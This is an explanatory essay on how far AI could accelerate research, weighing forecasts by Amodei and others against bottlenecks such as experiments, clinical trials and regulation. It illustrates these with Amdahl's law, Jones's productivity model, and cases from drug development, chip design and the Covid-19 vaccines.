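Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that if AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

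He gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate of discovery. The same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck, and they often do it with little money. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

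The argument works best for connections that people overlooked in data they already had. But part of the delay with CRISPR came from missing data. In 2005, researchers noticed that the DNA between CRISPR's repeats matched viral DNA, which they could see only because others had sequenced enough viruses by then. Repeated success also has another explanation, which is that a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money, equipment and students, which make a second discovery more likely.

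McCarty's point that biologists must first measure how real cells work also applies to inventing tools. But he shows that some delays could shrink. Biologists usually copy DNA inside *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. Bacteria that grew twice as fast would save a day or two per experiment, and one species from a salt marsh already doubles every 9.4 minutes.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments would still need several rounds. He and his critics disagree mainly about how many rounds of experiments a discovery needs, and nobody has measured that.

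### Getting more from each experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, think experiments would slow it down less than people expect. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shops and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse would only cut the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour. Faster thinking alone would likewise leave experiments as slow as before, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could also reduce the time spent on experiments. It could realise that old observations already answer a question, find a quicker test, run many cruder tests at once, or put several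 questions into one experiment and untangle the results.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them separately takes 1,000 wells. A researcher could instead give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten wells, one for each digit. Each well gets every compound whose number has a 1 in that position. The bacteria die only in the wells that correspond to the 1s in the active compound's number, so one round of ten tests identifies it.

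Testing compounds in pools fails if several are active or if one cancels another's effect, and biologists can seldom rule out either problem in advance. Running many crude tests in parallel doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as one caused by differences between mice and people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers could trust it before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. But few things affect a planet's orbit, and astronomers had measured them precisely. Many more things can affect a biology experiment. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical had leaked from a rubber gasket. A smarter investigator might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to check.

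The Human Genome Project is a good example of people removing a bottleneck. Better methods and machines let researchers map most of the genome in the project's last two years, and it finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Researchers can speed up sequencing by splitting a genome into pieces and reading them at the same time, but they can't use that method to shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for ten years.

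### Testing on human tissue

Drug developers could learn more before a trial by testing drugs on human tissue instead of animals. An *organ chip* holds living human cells in tiny channels, with fluid flowing past them much as blood would. An *organoid* is a small cluster of human cells that develops some of an organ's structure. If chips and organoids predict patients' reactions better than animals do, they have higher predictive validity, which in Scannell's model can matter more than testing many more candidates.

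The company Emulate tested its liver chip on 27 drugs. According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the chip had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of harmful drugs it flagged) and a specificity of 100% (the share of safe drugs it passed). If 100 of a company's 1,000 candidates would damage patients' livers, a test with those rates would catch 87 of them and reject no safe ones. But a perfect score on a handful of safe drugs is weak evidence. Even if the chip had passed all ten of ten safe drugs, its true specificity could be as low as about 70%, and the company would then reject 270 of its 900 safe candidates.

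VivoSim Labs (2026) reports that its own liver model flagged ten out of ten drugs that had passed animal tests and later showed signs of harming people's livers in trials. This suggests that human cells can reveal dangers that animal tests miss. But a test that flagged every drug would have flagged all ten, so the model's results on safe drugs matter just as much.

A liver model can't show whether a drug improves memory, and a company with a safe drug must still run the trial. Better models therefore save time mainly by preventing trials that would fail. *Mini lab-grown human organs to boost search for new treatments*, from the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, cites studies suggesting that lab-grown organs could cut the industry's research costs by 10–26% and bring promising drugs to full-scale development nearly a fifth sooner. These figures are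 probably optimistic, because the government was announcing a £20 million organoid laboratory when it cited them.

US policy now allows such tests but does not require them. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal studies" in its regulations with "nonclinical studies", a term that covers cell tests, organ chips, computer models and animals. The FDA (2026) states that it has not banned animal studies or changed its standards of evidence. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. Animal studies may remain important when a drug's harm involves several organs, according to the same article.

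Companies could save money under the rule if the new methods prove good enough. Nexithon Technologies reports that a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys or other primates at up to $50,000 each, which comes to as much as $7.2 million. But regulators elsewhere may still want the animal data. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* describes getting international agreement as one of the main problems facing the FDA's plan.

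### Measuring the result sooner

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, already has an excellent animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and testing drugs on them predicts which ones will work. Asimov Press reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Choosing a better drug does little to shorten the trials, because fractures are fairly rare and companies must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that a drug prevents them. This costs $500 million to $1 billion.

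Researchers could shorten a trial by judging the drug on a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy such as bone density in place of fractures. Asimov Press cites a study that found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers than in solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early measures for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours.

To validate a surrogate, researchers must also measure the outcome it stands in for. Women with denser bones have fewer fractures, but a drug might make bones both denser and more brittle. Sodium fluoride seems to have done this. In a trial published in 1990, it raised the density of patients' spines by about a third without clearly reducing spinal fractures, and patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. To find out whether bone density is a good surrogate, researchers need trials of several drugs that record both density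 and fractures. They can then check whether the drugs that raised density most also prevented the most fractures. These trials must last long enough for fractures to occur, so only later trials can save time by measuring density alone.

If earlier trials kept scans and blood samples along with records of what later happened to the patients, AI could search them for a better early signal without a new trial. The data may be hard to get, though. Asimov Press describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as an endpoint, in which the main obstacles were trial data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow approval process. Shaywitz, who worked on early measurements at the drug company Merck, recalls that even a company's own teams wanted a great deal of validation before they would drop a drug because of such a measurement. Regulators set a far higher standard.

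Old trials are less useful when a drug works in a new way. Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. In September 2026, the company announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If the trial had measured only lipoprotein(a) levels, pelacarsen could have looked successful.

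### Smaller and more flexible trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. Standard statistical calculations support his argument. A trial must record about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, but only about 65 if the drug halves the death rate. However well a drug works, though, large trials are also needed to detect rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

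A trial can be smaller if it enrolls only the patients a drug is likely to help. Suppose a drug helps only a quarter of patients. Its average benefit in a mixed group is a quarter of its average benefit among those patients, and a trial of the mixed group needs about 16 times as many people, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit. If a mixed trial needs 1,600 patients, a trial of responders alone needs about 100, and the company has to screen about 400 people to find them. Doctors already select patients this way for trastuzumab, a drug for breast cancers that make too much of a protein called HER2.

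*Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025), a manifesto for using AI in trials, proposes using AI systems to identify patients who are likely to respond to a treatment. The systems would usually have to learn this from treated patients, some of whom responded and some of whom didn't. A system that searches thousands of possible markers in a small trial will also find some that correlate with response only by chance, so researchers would need new patients to confirm the markers it chose.

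An *adaptive trial* changes as results arrive, under rules that researchers set in advance. They may drop a failing drug or move from one phase to the next without stopping. In a *platform trial*, they test several drugs against one shared control group and can add new drugs later. With 200 people in each group, testing five drugs in separate trials requires 2,000 people, while testing them in one platform trial requires 1,200. CTTI's *Advancing Real Time Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025) lists STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, as an example of a study that tests many treatments under one plan.

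Checking the results more often also raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work if researchers analyse the data once, but about a 14% chance if they check five times and stop at the first success. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. Researchers can also adapt a trial only if results arrive while there is still time to change it. If patients join over one year and the outcome takes three years to observe, everyone will have joined before the first results arrive.

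The US health department launched a programme called SURPASS on 30 September to develop trials of this kind (HHS, 2026). It will support teams for five years while they try to merge the phases, analyse data continuously and automate trial administration. Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, saw no reason not to aim for cutting the cost tenfold and the time by at least half, but said the savings were hard to quantify (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). Teams had until 30 November to submit summaries of their proposals (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, 2026, *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs*), so the programme has no results yet.

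Doctors for America objects in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that trials with fewer people could miss rare or delayed harms. The one-in-1,000 example shows why this concern is justified. The group wants the government to publish in advance how it will decide when a computer model can stand in for patients.

### Simulated trials

Some companies try to predict the results of trials. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates people who meet a trial's entry requirements and models how the drug would affect them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several trials whose results nobody knew yet. By October, six of the results were known.

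| Drug or vaccine | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for muscular dystrophy | no significant benefit | yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | success | yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | weak benefit | yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | failure | yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | success | yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | success | no |

A person tossing a coin for each of six trials would get at least five right about 11% of the time, because 7 of the 64 possible sequences of right and wrong guesses have at most one mistake. The record is therefore encouraging but could easily be luck.

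A coin flip is also the wrong baseline, because specialists can often guess better than chance from a drug's earlier results. But some of BioinvestGPT's predictions were not obvious. Novartis had expected del-desiran to sell $5 billion a year at its peak, and its shares fell 11% when the trial missed its goal. Someone who predicted success every time would also have done worse than BioinvestGPT on these six trials.

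A convincing test would require the company to predict every trial in some category, such as all Phase III trials due to finish in 2027, so that it couldn't pick the easy ones. It would publish the predictions beforehand with a strict definition of success. A prediction of "weak benefit" is too vague, because such a drug can pass or fail its trial. The company should also give probabilities, so that judges could penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. The judges would then compare the company's record with those of specialists and of a simple formula based on the disease, the phase and the genetic evidence.

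The test would need many more than six trials. If a simple rule is right 58% of the time and the simulator 75%, it would take about 60 trials to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Old trials are less useful for this, because their results may be in a model's training data. BioinvestGPT has also predicted failure in trials that are still pending: two Phase III trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab, and Phase II trials of zasocitinib in two bowel diseases. But trials of the same drug tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated trials.

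Even an imperfect simulator could save a lot of time. Suppose 29 of 100 drugs entering Phase II would succeed, and a simulator correctly identifies 80% of those that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail. A company that tested only the predicted successes would run about 37 trials instead of 100, but it would find 23 useful drugs instead of 29, so patients would lose six. The losses might be concentrated in the diseases that most need new ideas. Diana Gallagher of Biogen told Reuters that only two biologics, the broad class of drugs that includes litifilimab, have ever won approval for lupus, so an AI trained on that history may lean towards predicting failure.

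SURPASS includes a more modest use of simulation. A *digital twin* is a model that predicts how a particular patient would fare, for example without the new drug. Researchers still assign patients to treatment at random, but adjust each patient's result for the twin's prediction. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs about 25% fewer patients. Poor predictions wouldn't reduce the number of patients needed, but they wouldn't bias the comparison either, because the trial would still have a real control group. Replacing that group with twins would reduce the number further but remove this protection against bias.

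### Faster permission to start

Regulators could shorten some waits without new science. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, without a second review like the FDA's. Asimov Press, relying on informal interviews with industry leaders, reports that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast. Faster early trials would also help AI by supplying the human data that models of disease lack.

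The FDA (2026) is testing a faster review process, in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. Only eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions are expected to take part at first, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026). The agency has also clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a first trial, after finding that some companies submitted too much. It estimates that companies can save six to 12 months this way (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). That would be 5–10% of the average 117 months from preclinical work to approval.

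UA.News' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to speed up clinical trials* describes a plan by two members of Congress to create permanent networks of trial sites, so that companies don't have to set up new ones for each drug. The bill aims to cut research costs and recruitment time by at least 30%, but its Republican sponsor doesn't expect the House to consider it before 2027.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines could and couldn't skip

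The Covid-19 vaccines show what happens when money and regulation stop being the main obstacles. The table follows Moderna's vaccine through 2020.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the virus's genome to final vaccine design | 11–13 January | 2 days |
| Design to first dose in a volunteer | 13 January–16 March | 63 days |
| First dose to start of Phase III | 16 March–27 July | 133 days |
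| Start of Phase III to first result on protection | 27 July–16 November | 112 days |
| Result to emergency authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 days |

Scientists could design the vaccine in two days because they had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which protein to use. A perfect AI designer would have saved at most those two days, though it might have sped up the earlier research.

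Public money and parallel work saved much more time. Companies normally wait for good results before they pay for the next trial or a factory. In 2020 governments carried much of the financial risk, so manufacturers made doses they would have had to throw away if the vaccines had failed. Moderna prepared for Phase III while earlier trials were still running, and regulators gave its data priority.

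The 112 days of Phase III were harder to compress. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, so six weeks passed before anyone's infection could count. Researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus. The first result came from 95 infections among about 30,000 volunteers, with 90 of those infections in the placebo group. The trial was fast because the pandemic had made the virus common. If it had been a tenth as common, researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as much follow-up to see as many infections. The FDA also wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of safety follow-up after their last dose.

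Amodei cites these vaccines, which went from first human dose to emergency authorisation in nine months, as evidence that trials go quickly when a product works very well. The vaccines' strong effect helped, because trials of weaker vaccines would have needed more infections to show that they worked. He adds that regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. But the dosing schedule and the wait for immunity would have taken six weeks of that. Approval in two months would have required regulators to accept antibody levels as a surrogate for protection, or researchers to infect volunteers deliberately.

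Some evidence about the vaccine's safety emerged only after the trial. Doctors did not recognise its rare risk of heart inflammation, mostly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had received it.

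## How much faster each field could move

According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design, so faster design could have saved at most two days.

Suppose a part takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast. Then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

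If AI makes one part of a project instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) for the whole project, where *s* is the share of the original time that part took. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to a biomedical project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast would shorten the project by just under 5%. Early users of Kosmos, a research system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, estimate that it does six months of research in a day. A whole project would speed up that much only if it consisted entirely of work that Kosmos can do.

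### The time a drug and a chip would save

A drug company typically spends 30 to 48 months finding a molecule worth developing. The average drug then takes 117 months to go from preclinical work to approval. If the search takes 39 months, the total is 156 months.

Verkor estimates that a complex chip takes 18 to 36 months to reach tape-out, with a midpoint of 27. Each manufacturing run takes three to six months, or about 4.5. Most chips need at least two runs, so the table includes two, but not the time engineers need between them to find and fix the fault. It also assumes that verification takes half of the time before tape-out.

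| Project | What AI does instantly | Months before | Months after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | finds the molecule | 156 | 117 | 1.3 times |
| Drug | finds the molecule and reviews the application | 156 | 101 | 1.5 times |
| Chip | everything before tape-out except verification | 36 | 22.5 | 1.6 times |
| Chip | everything before tape-out | 36 | 9 | 4 times |

The chip has a large advantage only if AI takes over verification too. A faulty first chip would also lengthen the project by a larger proportion than it does now. If AI designed the chip instantly, the project would take 4.5 months if the first chip worked and twice as long if it needed one re-spin.

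The speed-up for drugs depends heavily on when you start counting. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a study in which the median drug for a new target took 28 years from the start of the research to its first clinical trial, and gives about eight years for trials and approval. If AI made the early research instant, the total would fall from 36 years to eight, a speed-up of 4.5 times, which is slightly better than the chip's. But researchers spent much of those 28 years on experiments or waiting for tools that did not yet exist. If AI removed half of the 28 years, the speed-up would be 1.6 times.

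Some engineers would gain as little as drug developers. A battery maker that spends one year on design and two years on an ageing test would finish 1.5 times as fast if design took no time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the other stages stay as slow as before, and companies have good reason to speed them up. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced it could go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its system uses AI to design drugs. Capable built its own animal facility, had its experimental procedures approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby.

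### When money can move to the slow tasks

Capable spent its money on the steps that caused delays. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models what happens when every laboratory does this. It treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks to make the most progress. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how far good results in one task can make up for poor results in another.

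Jones represents the last of these with a number, θ (theta), in the formula

progress = (average of each task's output raised to the power θ)^(1/θ)

A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. If θ is 1, progress is the ordinary average of the two outputs, so it also grows without limit. If θ is −1, progress is their harmonic mean, which stays below 2 because the unimproved task limits it.

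Jones estimates that θ is about −1 in a typical field. According to official figures, about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries pays for people, and the other third pays for machines and everything else. If the machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.5 for the same third because it leaves out the money the laboratory saves. A task's delay here is one divided by its output. When θ is −1 and a laboratory divides its money in the best way, the tasks that receive a third of the money also cause a third of the delay. Removing that delay makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to the work that people do. This raises spending on that work to 1.5 times its earlier level and makes the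 work 1.5 times as fast, so the total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

A laboratory can spend its savings on the slow tasks, by hiring more analysts or testing more cells, but the money can't shorten a trial that follows each patient for 52 weeks. It could pay for 50% more trials, run in parallel. A company might then finish more drugs each year, though each drug would take as long as before.

The figure of 2.25 is also a generous estimate for AI, because the third of spending that doesn't go to people includes buildings, electricity and laboratory equipment. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling falls to 1.44. Still, Jones calculates that if annual productivity growth rose by a factor of 1.44, from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

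### What happens when AI takes over people's tasks

AI can do more by taking over work that people do now than by improving work that machines already do. For infinitely productive AI and a θ of −1, Jones's result comes down to a simple formula:

highest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of today's spending on tasks that AI doesn't do)²

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the remaining human tasks account for half of today's spending (three quarters of two thirds), so the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90%, they account for one fifteenth, and the ceiling is 225. These figures assume that AI also does everything machines do now. The last column of the table applies the formula to a laboratory where ordinary equipment still does half of the machine tasks, at its present speed and cost.

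| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if AI does all machine tasks | Ceiling if ordinary equipment still does half of them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| all | no limit | 36 |

The enormous numbers appear only when AI does almost everything. At 90%, leaving ordinary equipment in place reduces the ceiling from 225 to 18.

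Complete automation alone wouldn't produce a very large speed-up either. In another of Jones's examples, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, which makes them four times as productive per dollar as people. If equally productive machines took over the remaining tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. For a much larger gain than that, AI would have to do most of the work and do it far more cheaply than people.

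Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He doesn't calculate figures for each field, but published costs allow rough estimates. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that companies spend $516 million per approved drug, including failures, of which $139 million goes to preclinical work. Developing a large 2-nanometre chip design from scratch costs an estimated $725 million. We assume that two tape-outs cost $50 million each and that verification takes 60% of the total, the low end of the published range.

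| θ | Drug: AI does all preclinical work | Chip: AI does all but verification and manufacturing | Chip: AI does all but manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (weaker bottlenecks) | 2.6 times | 2.5 times | 380 times |
| −1 | 1.9 times | 1.8 times | 53 times |
| −2 (stronger bottlenecks) | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 20 times |

These are ceilings on progress per dollar, and no real project would reach them. For example, AI can't make preclinical work free, because much of it involves animals. But the comparison agrees with the one based on time. The chip's ceiling is many times higher than the drug's if AI takes over verification, whatever the value of θ, but no higher if it doesn't. AI could take over verification because it runs mostly on computers, but it couldn't take over a Phase III trial.

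### Whether the model fits a new technology

The value of −1 for θ comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found that θ was below zero in every one of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields they analysed. They estimated θ from differences between researchers, not between the machines they used. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines. That is plausible, but people in a team can compensate for a weak colleague in ways that a computer can't compensate for a slow experiment, so bottlenecks between thinking and experiments could be stronger than those between researchers. Jones suggests measuring θ directly by changing how well AI and people do each task in a research project and seeing how the result changes.

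Past speedups indirectly support a low θ. Jones, an economist, notes that his computer needs a minute for a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate. Similarly, in drug development, DNA sequencing became a billion times faster while the number of new drugs per dollar fell. If sequencing had taken 5% of research spending, the model's ceiling for that improvement would have been only 1.1 times, and rising costs elsewhere could easily have hidden it. Drug development as a whole still hasn't become faster, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to Blekhman.

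The model may be too pessimistic because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. A new tool can make a slow task unnecessary, as the replicon did in hepatitis C research. Over many years, researchers can also reorganise their work around a new tool, so bottlenecks may limit progress less than they first appear to.

But new tools also create work. After AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions, according to a study cited in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026). The gains may also shrink over time. Jones's multiples describe the first jump in the rate of progress, and he cites evidence that progress becomes harder as a field advances.

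### Fewer tests instead of faster ones

Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages and multiply them:

scientific productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

Design is measured by the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and testing by the number of tests a scientist can perform in a given time. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing from 1% to 10%. Researchers then need about ten tests per success instead of 100, so productivity rises tenfold even though each test takes as long as before. Amdahl's law does not capture this benefit because it applies to a fixed number of tests.

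Because the stages multiply, a tenfold gain in any one of them is a tenfold gain overall, whereas under Jones's harmonic mean the other stages would limit the overall gain. Gains here are limited because no stage's chance of success can exceed 100%. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI doubled that share, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, and if AI never chose a bad drug, they would produce ten times as many. Patients would have more new drugs each year, though each drug would still take as long to reach them.

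The formula can mislead if people apply it to the wrong test. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, researchers look for a molecule that binds to a protein, and they use a binding assay to judge success. By that measure, the antibody models of 2025 raised productivity more than a hundredfold, but AI-discovered drugs have so far done only about as well as other drugs in Phase II trials.

Agrawal and colleagues expect large gains in parts of biology with plenty of data, and smaller ones in theoretical physics, which needs no wet lab but depends on new concepts. In materials science, a branch of engineering, they expect AI to propose compounds faster than laboratories can make them. They think machine-learning research will move especially fast, because researchers can test a new idea by running code. Their forecasts therefore don't divide fields into fast engineering and slow biology.

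### What the forecasters expect

The best-known forecast, Amodei's, is for 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, or about ten times today's pace. In Jones's model, with θ at −1, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to reach that pace, even if it did them infinitely well. That share rises to 78% if ordinary equipment still does half of the machine tasks. Many of the human tasks in biology involve handling cells, animals and patients, so Amodei's forecast requires either capable robots or far fewer experiments.

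Jones sees another problem with forecasts about overall health: people would live much longer only if researchers made progress on many diseases at once. A person who survives cancer may still die of heart disease or develop dementia. The diseases with the slowest progress would limit the overall gain, much as the slowest task holds back a project.

Hassabis makes a bolder claim about drugs in a remark that Agrawal and colleagues quote: designing one takes ten years on average, and "we can maybe reduce that from years to maybe months or maybe even weeks". Cutting ten years to three months would be a 40-fold speed-up. That might be possible for finding a molecule, although this step already takes well under ten years. Trials and approval alone take about eight years, so a finished medicine couldn't be developed that fast under anything like today's rules.

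Epoch AI is more cautious, although Google DeepMind commissioned its report. It forecasts that by 2030 the physical side of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side. It expects AI to automate many of a software engineer's daily tasks, though the need for human supervision may slow open-ended projects. In molecular biology, it expects AI to predict how proteins and small molecules fit together, answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures, and reduce the laboratory time each target needs. But it thinks the drugs that will be approved by 2030 are already in development, so AI is unlikely to have contributed to them.

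Epoch AI expects AI assistants to raise productivity in desk work by at least 10–20%, based on trials in which software engineers used an early coding assistant from late 2023. The effect could be much larger with newer systems, but one careful trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. Even doubling the pace of desk work would save a drug project little time if desk work is only a small part of it.

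Some economists expect much less than the AI companies do. Agrawal and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would enlarge the economy by at most 0.9% over ten years. He left out any change in how science works because he thought a large one unlikely in that time. The growth economist Charles Jones (a different Jones from the model's author) has suggested that growth could reach 10% a year if AI takes over innovation. In more recent work, which is closer to Amdahl's law, he calculates that automating all mental work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%.

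### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasts about mathematics and software have been the easiest to check. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that AI could solve FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as early as 2027. AI did so about a year after that forecast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest group of problems, and that Epoch AI then declared that group too easy to be informative. In July 2025, the best score on an earlier version was about 5%.

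Epoch AI also expected models to solve SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, in 2026. That forecast is hard to judge because OpenAI found in February 2026 that many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Both forecasts were about what AI can do, not how much faster mathematicians or software companies would get results.

Evidence of faster research is less clear. Agrawal and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't. But productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, and more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. The range of topics also shrank by nearly 5%. Blekhman cites a survey of executives in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had no measurable effect on their productivity over three years. The gains may only be delayed.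 Companies invested heavily in computers for more than ten years before productivity rose in the late 1990s, and by then many had reorganised their work around the technology.

Nobody can test Amodei's forecast yet, because the five to ten years it covers begin only when AI is much more capable than people. He wrote in 2024 that this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. Epoch AI's forecast about drugs may be testable sooner, because an approval of zasocitinib would be evidence against it if physical simulation counts as AI.

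The clearest missed target so far is from Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In November 2026, BioSpace reported that the company still hadn't begun a trial or announced which drugs it was developing. The company had just raised $5 billion, the largest such investment in biotechnology history, after raising $2.1 billion in May, which brought its total to at least $7.7 billion.

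Isomorphic hasn't started a trial, so this delay arose earlier, in the stages that AI is supposed to speed up most. The company may have chosen unusually difficult targets, decided to improve its software before committing to a drug, or found that a well-designed molecule still has to go through slow rounds of chemistry and animal testing. Outsiders can't tell which, because Isomorphic has published so little about its projects.

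Isomorphic has enough money for the slow tasks. At the average of $516 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures, $7.7 billion would pay for about 15 drugs. If its first trial began in early 2027 and the drug took the usual eight years from there to approval, patients would get it in about 2035.
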